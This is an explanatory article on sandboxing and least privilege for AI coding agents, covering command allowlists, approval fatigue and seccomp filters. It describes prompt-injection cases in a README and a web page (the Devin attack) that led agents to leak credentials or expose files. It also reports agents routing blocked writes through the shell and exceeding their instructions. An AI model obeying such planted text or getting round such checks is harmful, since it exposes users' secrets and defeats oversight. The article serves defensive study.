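# Kernel-Level Restriction and Least Privilege for AI Agents

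## Agents, system calls and the principle of least privilege

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose the next action. For coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, the most general tool is the shell, the command interpreter people use to run programs on Unix-like machines. With a shell, an agent can run tests, install packages and search a codebase. It can also delete a home directory or send a private key to a stranger's server, because its commands normally run with all the permissions of the user who started the agent.

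Developers limit what agents can do in two broad ways. Some check each command against a list of approved patterns before it runs. Others have the operating system refuse certain operations, no matter which command led to them.

### From the model's output to the kernel

An agent's model cannot run commands itself. If a user asks the agent to fix a failing test, the model may start by requesting a run of that test. In the interface documented on Anthropic's *Bash tool* page, Claude does this by replying with a block of structured text that names a command, such as `pytest tests/test_login.py`. The application that called the model, which developers often call the harness, then runs the command in its own session of bash, a common shell, and sends back the output. The session stays open between calls, so the working directory and any variables set earlier carry over to the next command.

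*Quine* (Ke, 2026) presents an agent runtime with an unusually simple division of labour between a local program and a remote model. The local program, about 3,100 lines of Go, stores the conversation history and manages processes. The model keeps no state between calls and has only four actions available: run a shell command, spawn a child agent, replace the current process with a fresh one, or exit. File edits and compilation go through the shell command.

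To run the test, Bash expands any variables and wildcards in the text and finds the program. It then makes a copy of itself (a "fork"), and the copy replaces its own code with that of pytest (an "exec"). The new process can compute freely in its own memory, but it has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, for every access to files, the network or other processes. Each request to the kernel is a system call, or syscall.

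To read the test file, pytest makes an "open" call, passing the file's path and a flag for reading. The kernel finds the file, checks its permissions against the identity of the calling process, and returns either an error or a file descriptor, a small number the process uses to refer to a file, directory or socket that the kernel has already opened for it. From then on, pytest uses this number to read the file, and the kernel does not look up the path again. When pytest finishes, bash receives its exit status, the harness collects the printed output, and the model receives text showing which assertion failed.

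The harness has both the user's request and the command, but the request never reaches the kernel. The kernel has a process, a call number and some arguments, and nothing in the "open" call records that a model chose it or that the user wanted a test fixed.

### Whose authority a command uses

The identity that the kernel checks comes from the parent process. According to the Linux manual's *credentials(7)* page, a child process gets copies of its parent's user and group IDs at the fork, and the "real" IDs, which determine who owns the process, stay the same through the exec. A specially marked program such as sudo can change the effective ID, usually to gain authority. So the harness, bash, pytest and whatever pytest starts all act as the user. If the user can read a file of cloud passwords, so can a test script that the agent downloaded. Child processes also inherit environment variables,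 where developers often keep API keys.

In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) use the term ambient authority for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens for the right person. Unix file permissions work this way. The caller of "open" presents no credential, and the call succeeds or fails depending on who the caller is.

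The classic problem with this arrangement is the "confused deputy", which Miller and colleagues retell in simplified form. A compiler has permission to write to a file named BILL, where it keeps billing records. It also lets users name a file for debugging output. When a user names BILL, the compiler overwrites the billing records, using its permission for the wrong purpose. Because that permission was ambient, the compiler could not mark it as "for billing only" when it opened the file.

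An agent is a deputy of this kind, with much more authority. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that reads a project's README file, in which an attacker has suggested running shell commands as part of the code analysis. The agent runs them, they inherit credentials from the environment, and an outgoing request carries those credentials to the attacker, even though no program in the chain has a bug.

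*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares such an agent to software running at ring 0, the processor mode reserved for the kernel. This is not literally true, since an agent that an ordinary user starts still cannot read other users' private files, and the kernel still checks every call. But the paper is right that the agent has no second, lower level of authority for actions that originate in a web page rather than in the user's request.

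### Two meanings of "capability"

Security researchers have proposed capabilities as a remedy for ambient authority, though the term often causes confusion. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may access the object it names. Today the term usually means an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and determines what its holder may do with that object. A program that has to present a capability must specify which authority it is using. The compiler could hold one capability to BILL for billing and take a separate one from the user for the debugging file.

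Linux uses the word "capability" for something else. Traditional Unix had one all-powerful administrator account, root, and since version 2.2 Linux has split root's power into units called capabilities, as the Linux manual's *capabilities(7)* page explains. One of these, CAP_CHOWN, is the power to change the ownership of any file on the system. Miller and colleagues point out that the list of such units is fixed and finite, so none of them can stand for a single file. Linux capabilities also do little to restrict agents, because an agent started by an ordinary user typically has none and can still read that user's private keys. Below, "capability" alone means the unforgeable reference.

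File descriptors in ordinary Unix closely resemble capabilities. A descriptor is a number that refers to an entry in a table in kernel memory, so a process cannot invent a working one. Each descriptor also carries the access mode under which the kernel opened the file. Miller and colleagues call descriptors only nearly equivalent to capabilities, partly because processes pass descriptors to one another through sockets governed by ordinary file permissions.

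### Least privilege and its companions

Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial also contains the principle behind nearly every proposal for restricting agents. This is least privilege, the principle that a program or user should have only the authority needed for its job. They argue that it limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of programs to audit after a privilege is misused. Both reasons apply even when the program isn't malicious, which makes the principle well suited to agents, since an agent that misreads an instruction can do the same damage as one under an attacker's control.

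Two of their other principles concern how to build the limit. One is complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object and designers to be suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. File descriptors are such a scheme, because a process that has opened a file can usually keep reading it after the owner withdraws permission.

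A system with fail-safe defaults refuses whatever nobody has explicitly allowed. Saltzer and Schroeder argue for this because it makes mistakes easier to notice. If someone leaves a needed permission off a list of allowed actions, the program breaks and its user complains. With a list of forbidden actions, an omission breaks nothing and can leave a security hole open for years. However, an agent under fail-safe defaults will run into refusals during legitimate work, and a user who tires of them may switch the limit off.

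A sandbox is the set of limits under which a process and its child processes run. Covering child processes matters because a check inside one tool does not bind a process that another tool starts. Li and colleagues found this weakness when they tested the three coding agents named above in fresh containers. The agents checked file paths in individual tools, so when an agent's file-writing tool refused a write, the same write went through the shell. The tests covered one model, in non-interactive mode, on particular product versions, so the details may have changed since, but the weakness is a general one.

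A sandbox's reliability depends on its trusted computing base, all the code that must work correctly for the sandbox's limits to hold. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms small enough to inspect line by line. A modern kernel is far too large for that, but it applies a given rule the same way each time. When a language model judges which actions are safe, it becomes part of the trusted computing base. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, observe that if a monitor correctly denies access 99% of the time, attackers can systematically search for the other 1% and exploit it. A rule written into the agent's instructions is weaker still, because the model receives it in the same input as the untrusted text the rule is supposed to control.

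### Why agents are a hard case

To apply least privilege, someone has to know what a program needs to do, and with conventional software the developer usually does. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that apps on Android and iOS, for example, declare their permissions in advance, and the user grants them before the app can use the corresponding features. An outsider can also examine an app's code and question permissions it doesn't seem to need, such as a torch app's access to the contact list.

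Christodorescu and colleagues argue that with agents there is no particular program to examine and no developer to write the access policy. A language model can compute so many different functions that it "represents all possible programs at once". In place of the developer there is only a user, who types a request in ordinary language and may know nothing about security. Their example is a browser agent asked to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The least-privilege policy for this task would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and would deny it access to everything else in GitLab and in the user's browser session. Nobody could have written that policy before the request arrived. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the policy has to change, and by that time the model's input contains whatever strangers have posted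 on the page.

The argument is persuasive for exact policies but less so for rough ones. An agent that works in one code repository rarely needs the user's photographs or browser cookies, whatever the task, and an administrator can block access to them without predicting any request. A login shell, like an agent, has no fixed job, and Unix has always let it act with the user's full authority, which was tolerable because the user typed the commands.

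People other than the user can also instruct an agent through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in data that the agent reads. The model may then follow them as if they came from the user, because it receives the system prompt, the user's request, tool output and file contents together and has no reliable way to tell them apart. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Devin, a software agent, that used only functions Devin was supposed to have. A web page that Devin visited contained instructions to start a local web server over its entire file system, make the server public with a tool meant for testing, and send the address to the attacker.

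Training the model to ignore all instructions found in data would not solve prompt injection, because agents need some of those instructions. Tool documentation, for example, is outside text that tells the model what to do. An agent summarising one issue may also find that it depends on a second and sensibly read that too. Christodorescu and colleagues add that a model which refuses every planted instruction can still take a poisoned file name or argument from the data and use it. Least privilege limits what an attacker gains from an injection, but does not prevent the injection itself.

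### Where a limit can sit

On the way from the model's output to the disk, there are three places to put a limit.

The harness can first check a command as text, before bash receives it, by comparing the string with an allowlist of command patterns that the agent may run without asking the user. At this point the harness still has the user's request, but the command's effects are unknown. For example, `make test` runs whatever the project's Makefile currently contains, and the agent may have just edited that file. *Flowsh* (2026), a design for a shell that tracks where data came from, starts from the problem that nobody can reliably predict a command's effects from its text, because they depend on the context in which it runs.

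At the lower level of the system call, the kernel handles the actual operation, such as opening a particular path for writing, in the same way whether pytest, a Makefile or an obfuscated script requested it. The call doesn't include the reason for the operation.

The remaining option is to restrict access through the objects a process is given. Whoever starts the process can give it a descriptor for the project directory and remove its ability to open anything else by name. Its authority is then no longer ambient, because it depends on what the process was given rather than on what it may request.

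All three describe operations or objects, while users describe the results they want. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) proposes that permissions should follow from the developer's task, so that an agent told to fix a failing test does not also get write access to the pipeline, the automated scripts that build and release the software. A rule about file paths can express this restriction. But the agent can also make the test pass by deleting the failing assertion, and if the task requires write access to the test file, the good repair and the bad one may consist of the same system calls on the same file. Secrets raise a similar problem. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a coding agent needs an API key to upload a container image. Access control can grant or withhold the key, but the user wants the agent to use it only for that upload.

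Task-level intent is what the user wants done and not done, as opposed to which operations are permitted. It is an open question how much of this intent any of these limits can express, and who would write it down. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that people make errors when they must translate their protection needs into a radically different language. A coding agent's user would have to translate "fix the failing test" into a list of paths, network addresses and system calls.

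## Command allowlists and approval prompts

Most coding agents check a command as text before running it and ask the user about anything their rules don't cover. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 production agents and found that 15 ask users to approve operations while the agent works, and 14 accept rules written in advance. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do both.

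### How a harness applies command rules

In Claude Code, each rule goes on one of three lists: allow, ask or deny. This short set adapts the example in Anthropic's *Configure permissions*:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm run *)", "Bash(git commit *)"],
    "ask":   ["Bash(git merge *)"],
    "deny":  ["Bash(git push *)"]
  }
}
```

The asterisk stands for any text. `npm run` starts a script defined in the project, `git commit` records changes on the user's machine, and `git push` uploads them to a server. A developer might write these rules so that the agent can test and commit its own work, must ask before merging branches, and leaves publishing to a person.

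Suppose the agent proposes `npm run test && git push`, which runs the tests and, if they pass, uploads the changes. Claude Code splits the line at `&&` and checks each half against the deny list, then the ask list, then the allow list, applying the first rule that matches. Since `git push` is on the deny list, Claude Code refuses the whole line, even though it would have run the tests alone. If the second half were `git commit`, the line would run without a prompt, because both halves match allow rules. If the second half were `make docs`, the user would get a prompt, because no rule covers that command.

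In Claude Code, a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a developer who denies every `aws` command (the tool for Amazon's cloud) can't then allow the harmless `aws s3 ls`. Claude Code also strips certain wrappers from a command before matching it against the rules, so a rule for `npm test` still applies when the agent runs the tests under a time limit. It runs a built-in set of read-only commands, such as `ls` and `grep`, without approval, and prompts for commands that it can't parse.

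Codex compares the start of a command's argument list with a fixed prefix. In an example from OpenAI's *Rules*, a rule for `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change on GitHub, matches `gh pr view 7888` but not the same command with an option between `pr` and `view`. Codex splits a line into separate commands only if it consists of plain words joined by simple operators. If the line contains variables, wildcards or redirections, Codex treats it as one command, and a rule allowing `git add` can't approve it. An allow rule also grants more in Codex than in Claude Code because it lets the command run outside the sandbox.

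The order in which an agent checks its lists affects what a rule does. Docker's *Permissions* gives the order as deny, allow, ask. If a developer allows `git *` and puts `git push *` on the ask list, Docker's agents match the allow rule first and push without a prompt. Claude Code prompts for every push under the same rules. In the code editor Zed, hardcoded rules against commands such as deleting the entire disk take precedence over any rule the user writes, according to Zed's *tool permissions*.

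Users also create rules by answering prompts. Claude Code's prompt for `npm test` includes the option "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *", which saves an allow rule for all later sessions in that repository. Codex may propose a command prefix to save as a rule. Wang and colleagues observe that these approvals only widen what the agent may do, and that no agent they reviewed has a principled way to narrow it again.

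### Why a command's text does not settle its effect

`npm run test` runs whatever command the project's `package.json` file lists under the name `test`. If the agent edits that command, an existing rule will still approve `npm run test`, just as a rule for `make test` still applies after the agent edits the Makefile.

A rule that allows `python` followed by any text allows any Python program, including one the agent wrote and saved to disk earlier. Some development tools, such as `docker exec` and `devbox run`, take another command as their argument, so a broad rule for the tool also allows that command. Anthropic recommends a separate rule for each inner command.

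Build tools and package installers may run code written by strangers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs `cargo build`, the usual command for compiling a Rust program, on a project with a malicious dependency. The dependency's build script reads the user's private SSH key and modifies the shell's configuration. The approval prompt shows only a routine build command, so even an attentive user has no reason to refuse.

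Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. In 52 of them, one cause was a filter that checked the command instead of its effect. Denying `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, doesn't prevent deletion, because many other commands can delete them too. A single allowed command can also do very different things depending on its arguments and environment. The sample consists of failures and reported flaws, so it can't show how often such filters work, but it does show that these failures occur outside the laboratory.

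Anthropic writes that a deny or ask rule for a shell command "isn't a security boundary around the program", because it covers only the form in which Claude usually writes the command. Claude Code's file rules are similarly limited. They cover shell commands that Claude Code recognises, such as `cat`, but not a script that opens the file itself.

Making the patterns more detailed has limited benefit. Anthropic describes patterns that constrain a command's arguments as fragile. Its example is a rule meant to limit `curl`, a download program, to addresses on GitHub. The rule fails to match some legitimate ways of writing the same request, and it can't check where a redirect leads. In May 2026, the sample rules in Anthropic's own documentation included an overly broad one that allowed `git * main`, apparently to permit operations on the main branch. Claude Code now warns about that pattern at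 startup because the asterisk matches every git subcommand and every option before it, including one that makes git run another program.

The built-in filters have grown large. Zhong and colleagues counted 120 default rules in Codex (about 4,700 lines of code) and 122 in VS Code Copilot (about 5,600 lines). These rules must account for how other programs interpret their arguments, so a new option in one of those programs can make a rule wrong.

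A command allowlist follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, since a command that isn't on the list triggers an approval prompt instead of running. But this protects the system only if the person answering the prompt rejects harmful commands.

### Approval fatigue

According to Wang and colleagues, a single request, such as refactoring a login module, can trigger dozens of prompts. Users then tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* calls this "approval fatigue" and reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in internal use.

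Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Neither figure alone shows that users approve carelessly, because most proposed commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too. The same users' 39% rejection rate for Claude's plans is more telling, because it shows that they push back when they get something they can evaluate.

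To test whether people pay attention to permission prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Developers on their own machines may well do better, since the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. The decline is still consistent with fatigue, and even 17% is a poor rate for a control meant to stop dangerous commands.

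Surveys of developers support the same conclusion, though they rely on self-reports. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked 107 practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default (respondents could choose several answers). In addition, 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that careful review defeats the purpose of a fast agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

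Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files, and 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes were not significantly less likely to approve some type of action this way than everyone else (61% against 67%). Those who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice were more likely to do so than those who didn't (70% against 43%). Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more, but the gap remained after they adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Warning developers about the danger therefore looks like a weak remedy.

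Writing rules in advance should reduce the burden of approving actions, but people may write rules that leave most decisions to approval prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people with no professional software background supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This group saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for participants who reviewed every action individually, but blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under standing rules, participants had approved 133 when asked.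 Developers writing command patterns might choose differently, but "ask" is an attractive choice for anyone who can't foresee the cases a rule will cover.

Other users make the opposite mistake and write rules that allow too much. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. It also reported that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which amounts to nearly the same thing. Anthropic doesn't specify whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules, so the share of active users whose allowlist permitted arbitrary code could be nearly half or about a quarter. A quarter of interactive sessions also started with all permission prompts turned off.

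Anthropic responded by taking most of these decisions away from the user. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have run in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. In this mode, a language model classifier reviews actions in place of the user, after the deny and ask rules have applied. Auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, although Anthropic concedes that any list of such rules will be incomplete. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. In an earlier evaluation on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the classifier missed 17%, usually because it detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. Auto mode therefore looks much better than a tired reviewer, but it only screens commands and does not limit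 what an approved command can reach.

### What allowlists do well

Command rules use names that developers already know. Someone who has never heard of a system call can read "deny `git push`" and understand the restriction. A team can also keep these rules in the repository and review them like code.

Command rules can also distinguish operations that look the same at the kernel level. `git fetch` downloads changes and `git push` uploads them, often over an encrypted connection to the same server. A kernel rule that permits connections to that server permits both, whereas a command rule can allow one and refuse the other, at least when the agent writes the command in its usual form. This helps when an agent makes a mistake and isn't trying to get around the rule.

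Command allowlists and approval prompts don't require kernel support. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's permission rules work for PowerShell on Windows, where its built-in sandbox doesn't run natively. The rules also apply to the agent's other tools, such as file editors and connections to outside services, while the sandbox covers only shell commands.

A check in the harness can also give the model a reason for a refusal. When the kernel refuses an operation, the program gets an error code such as "permission denied", and the model has to guess the reason. The author of a Codex rule can attach a justification, which Codex may show with the refusal. OpenAI advises including an alternative, such as using the search tool `rg` instead of `grep`. In Claude Code, a user who answers "No" to an approval prompt can add a comment, which the model receives as the reason before it continues working.

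The user at the prompt also knows what the task was. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers most often interrupted an agent because it had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had requested (51%). Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. A person reading a prompt can sometimes catch a misunderstanding that an allow or deny rule can't detect. Prompts are therefore useful when they are rare and informative, but a long run of routine ones wastes the attention users need to catch such mistakes.

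### Why Cursor turned to sandboxing

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, used to rely on an allowlist to determine which commands the agent could run automatically. *Agent Sandboxing*, Cursor's forum announcement for version 2.0, says that overly broad entries give "the agent more permissions than desired". Its examples are `zsh` (a whole shell), `npx run`, and "even seemingly benign commands like find". `find` searches for files, but it can also delete them or run another program on each result.

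Cursor could have distinguished the safe uses of `find` from the dangerous ones, as Claude Code does, but its developers chose to "build secure sandboxing" rather than "extremely granular allowlist functionality". On macOS, Cursor's agent could then run commands automatically as long as the operating system kept them off the network and confined their writes to the open project and the temporary directory. Cursor presented this as a way to keep the existing level of security with fewer interruptions.

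With a sandbox, nobody has to predict what a particular combination of `find` options will do. The kernel blocks `find` from deleting files in the user's home directory outside the project, but the sandbox still allows it to delete the project's own source code. Users also have to answer approval prompts when a model requests to run a command outside the sandbox.

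## Filtering system calls with seccomp

Linux includes seccomp (short for "secure computing"), which lets a process limit the system calls that it and its child processes can make. A syscall filter has much less information than a command rule, since it receives little more than the call's number and raw arguments.

### From four calls to filter programs

Andrea Arcangeli wrote the first version of seccomp, which became part of Linux in 2005. As Edge (2015) recounts in *A seccomp overview*, Arcangeli wanted a marketplace where people could sell idle processor time and run strangers' code safely. A process that switched into this original mode, now known as strict mode, could make only four system calls: read, write, exit, and the one used to return from a signal handler. The kernel killed the process if it tried any other call. The process could no longer open files, so it could use only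 the file descriptors it already had. That is enough for a calculation that takes its input from a pipe, but the kernel would kill pytest before it could read any tests.

The marketplace did not succeed. Google Code's *Overview of the seccomp sandbox*, which documents an early attempt to build on strict mode, describes the mode's four permitted calls as far too few for most applications.

Since 2012, a process has been able to supply its own filter, which the kernel runs at every system call the process makes. The filter is a small program in the language of the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), which dates from 1992 and originally selected network packets for a monitoring tool. *Using seccomp to limit the kernel attack surface* (Kerrisk, 2023) lists Chrome, Firefox, OpenSSH and Docker among the software that uses seccomp.

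BPF is a deliberately limited language. A filter has one working register. It can jump only forward and can contain at most 4,096 instructions, so it always finishes. Filters usually slow a program only slightly. Edge reports a test in which a six-instruction filter added 25% to a program's running time, but that program did nothing except repeat one of the fastest system calls.

### What a filter receives and returns

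According to the Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)*, the kernel gives the filter this read-only record:

```c
struct seccomp_data {
    int   nr;                   /* system call number */
    __u32 arch;                 /* architecture */
    __u64 instruction_pointer;  /* address of the calling instruction */
    __u64 args[6];              /* up to six raw arguments */
};
```

The record doesn't include the program's name, the command that started it or any earlier calls. From these fields the filter computes one of eight verdicts, listed here from the strictest to the most permissive:

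| Verdict | What the kernel does |
|---|---|
| `KILL_PROCESS` | Ends the whole process |
| `KILL_THREAD` | Ends only the thread that made the call |
| `TRAP` | Skips the call and sends the thread a signal |
| `ERRNO` | Skips the call and returns an error number that the filter chose |
| `USER_NOTIF` | Pauses the thread and asks a supervising process |
| `TRACE` | Hands the call to a tracer, a debugger-like process, if there is one |
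| `LOG` | Logs the call and carries it out |
| `ALLOW` | Carries it out |

For an agent, `ERRNO` is usually more useful than `KILL_PROCESS`. A program that gets "permission denied" can print a message that the model reads, whereas a program that the kernel kills may leave only "Bad system call".

### A filter that blocks network sockets

A process needs a socket to use the network, and it creates one with the `socket` call. The first argument is a number that identifies the address family, such as internet or local (within the same machine). The following filter, adapted from the Linux man-pages, refuses every family except local. It is written for an ordinary 64-bit PC, and each line stands for one BPF instruction.

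```
0  load arch
1  if not x86-64, go to 9          # unexpected architecture
2  load nr
3  if above 0x3fffffff, go to 9    # alternative numbering (x32)
4  if not 41, go to 8              # 41 is "socket"
5  load args[0], lower 32 bits     # the address family
6  if 1, go to 8                   # 1 is local (AF_UNIX)
7  return ERRNO, "permission denied"
8  return ALLOW
9  return KILL_PROCESS
```

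If pytest opens a file, the filter jumps from line 4 to line 8 and the call goes ahead. If a test script tries to create an internet socket, the filter reaches line 7 and the script gets an error.

Nearly half of the filter stops programs from evading it by encoding the same call differently. System call numbers differ between architectures, and one processor can accept calls under several conventions. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* describes filtering on the number without checking the architecture as the biggest pitfall. Line 3 is necessary because the x32 convention has the same architecture value as normal 64-bit code but sets an extra bit in the call number. Without this line, a hostile program could request a socket under a number other than 41. Line 5 loads only half of the 64-bit argument because the kernel ignores the other half when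 it creates a socket. A rule that blocked a socket family by comparing all 64 bits would miss a call with extra bits set in the ignored half.

This filter is a deny list, and the man-pages strongly recommend an allow list instead, because a deny list needs an update whenever the kernel adds another dangerous system call. io_uring, an interface added in 2019, is an example. It lets a program queue operations in memory shared with the kernel, and these operations bypass the normal entry path where filters run. *Seccomp and deep argument inspection* (Edge, 2020) explains that by 2020 io_uring could already open files and make connections, and that developers expected its list of operations to grow. A complete version of the filter above should therefore also block io_uring's own system calls.

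The filter also doesn't affect sockets the process already has open. A harness has to close its own network connections before it starts a shell, or the shell may inherit them.

### Inheritance and permanence

A child process starts with its parent's filters and keeps them when it replaces its code with another program. If the harness puts the socket filter on bash, the filter also covers pytest, the scripts that pytest runs, and any compiled program those scripts download. This closes the gap that Li and colleagues found in agents whose checks covered individual tools.

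Once the kernel has installed a filter, no process can remove it. Edge describes installing a filter as, in effect, declaring that the code that runs afterwards is untrusted, and untrusted code would remove the filter if it could. A process may add more filters if the existing ones permit it. The kernel then runs all of them on each system call and applies the strictest result, so an added filter can only tighten the restrictions.

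Because a seccomp filter is permanent, the harness can't loosen it on an agent's long-lived shell. If the user decides to permit one download, the harness has to start the download from a process outside the filter.

An ordinary user's process must give up the ability to gain privileges through programs such as sudo before it can install a filter. Otherwise, an attacker could start a privileged program under a filter that skips the system call the program uses to drop its root privileges, but reports that the call succeeded. The program would then still have root privileges while running code that its developer assumed would run without them.

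### Why a filter cannot read a file path

When pytest opens a test file, it stores the path in its own memory and passes the system call a pointer to it. A seccomp filter receives only the pointer, a numeric address, and can't read the path stored there, so a call to open `tests/test_login.py` can look exactly like a call to open a private SSH key.

A seccomp filter can't distinguish between network destinations either. The `connect` call, which links a socket to a server, takes a pointer to the server's address, and the filter can't read the memory behind that pointer. It can therefore block all internet connections or none, but can't allow a package registry while refusing an attacker's machine. The same limit applies to the local sockets that the example filter permits, so the filter can't selectively block a service on the same machine that forwards requests to the internet.

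Some newer calls give the filter even less information. `openat`, the usual call for opening files, takes the flags that distinguish reading from writing as an ordinary argument, so a filter can block any attempt to open a file for writing. The newer `openat2` takes them in a structure behind a pointer, where the filter cannot read them.

The kernel's developers imposed this limit to prevent a race between checking a value and using it. Suppose a filter could read paths, and a hostile program had two threads sharing memory. One thread makes a system call to open a file, passing the address of the text `/project/notes.txt`. The filter reads the text and allows the call. Before the kernel reads the text again to find the file, the other thread overwrites it with the path of the user's SSH key. The kernel then opens the key, even though the check worked correctly. This attack fails when the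 filter checks only raw arguments, because another thread can't change them after the check.

The kernel could inspect pointers safely by copying the data once and using that copy for both the check and the call. In 2020, the seccomp developer Kees Cook proposed this for calls such as `openat2` that pass their arguments in a structure. It would have exposed the flags but not the path, which is behind another pointer inside the structure. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, opposed following pointers to that depth. Edge expected the first step within the year, but according to the current Linux kernel documentation, seccomp filters still cannot follow any pointers.

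That documentation also states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox". It describes filters as a way to reduce how much of the kernel a process can reach, and leaves rules about files and data to other mechanisms. Linux has kernel rules that work on file paths, but they are separate from seccomp.

### Passing the decision to a supervisor

Since 2019, a filter has been able to hand a call to another process through the `USER_NOTIF` verdict. The Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* refers to the filtered process as the target and to the other as the supervisor. When the target makes a call that the filter has marked, the kernel pauses the calling thread and sends the supervisor the same record that the filter received, along with the thread's ID. The supervisor is an ordinary program, so it can open the target's memory, follow a pointer and read the path. It then chooses between three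 kinds of reply:

- It can refuse, and the target gets an error.
- It can perform the operation itself and send back the result. If the target wanted to open a file, the supervisor can open it and place the descriptor in the target's table.
- It can tell the kernel to continue with the target's original call.

The man-pages include an example for `mkdir`, the call that creates a directory. If the path starts with `/tmp/`, the supervisor creates the directory. If it starts with `./`, the supervisor lets the original call continue. For any other path, the supervisor returns an error.

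The second branch brings back the race. After the supervisor has read `./sub` and replied "continue", the kernel rereads the path from the target's memory, which another thread may have changed in the meantime. The man-pages stress that user notification can't implement a security policy. A supervisor should let a call continue only when some other mechanism would block it if its arguments became dangerous.

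Refusing a call is safe because the kernel never carries it out. Acting on the target's behalf can also be safe if the supervisor copies the argument once, checks the copy and uses only that copy. The supervisor must also confirm that the target is still waiting, because a signal can interrupt the call and the target may then reuse the memory. A supervisor that skips this check could act on arbitrary bytes.

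*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes an agent sandbox that does use notification to enforce policy. When a confined program tries to connect to a server, Sandlock's supervisor copies the address, checks it against a list of permitted destinations, and makes the connection itself on a duplicate of the program's socket. The original call never continues, so the program can't swap the address after the check. This seems to solve the race, and it shows that the manual's prohibition is broader than its stated reason justifies.

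Sandlock also lets the harness inspect the arguments a program starts with. In this case, the original call has to continue, so the supervisor first freezes every process and thread that could change those arguments in memory. If it can't freeze them, it refuses the call.

This flexibility enlarges the trusted computing base, because Sandlock's roughly 7,000 lines of code include the supervisor, which handles requests from hostile programs. In a test with small messages, supervision also raised the median round trip from 20 to 55 microseconds, which hardly matters for an agent that waits much longer for each reply from its model. A supervisor that opens files for other programs can itself become a confused deputy.

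### Seven developers, one small program

Even without a supervisor, someone has to decide which calls to allow. Alhindi and Hallett (2025), in *Playing in the Sandbox*, watched seven developers do this. All had used seccomp before. One taught it at a university, one had written container software, and one exploited badly sandboxed programs. Each had an hour to sandbox the same 115-line C program and could use any documentation.

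The program was a simple watchdog that checked every two seconds whether a port on a remote server was open and logged the result. It renamed the log file once the file passed a certain size. Alhindi and Hallett expected the developers' solutions to be similar because the program had no hidden logic or unusual libraries. Six developers produced working filters, all using allow lists, but no two filters were the same.

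| Developer | Calls listed | Checked arguments? | Times they ran the code | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 9 | No | 9 | Omitted the exit call |
| P2 | 11 | Yes | 8 | None reported |
| P3 | 22 | No | 19 | Added calls "just in case" |
| P4 | 1 | No | – | No working filter |
| P5 | 26 | No | 20 | Omitted the exit call; too broad |
| P6 | 11 | No | 14 | None reported |
| P7 | 27 | No | 30 | Too broad |

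The developers agreed that the watchdog should have only the system calls it needed, but disagreed on which ones those were. Most began with strace, a tool that lists the system calls a program makes while it runs. P5 and P7 allowed everything in its output, even calls the watchdog made only at startup. Their filters permitted 15 calls that the watchdog didn't need, including the one that starts another program. An attacker who took over the watchdog could have used that call to run new processes.

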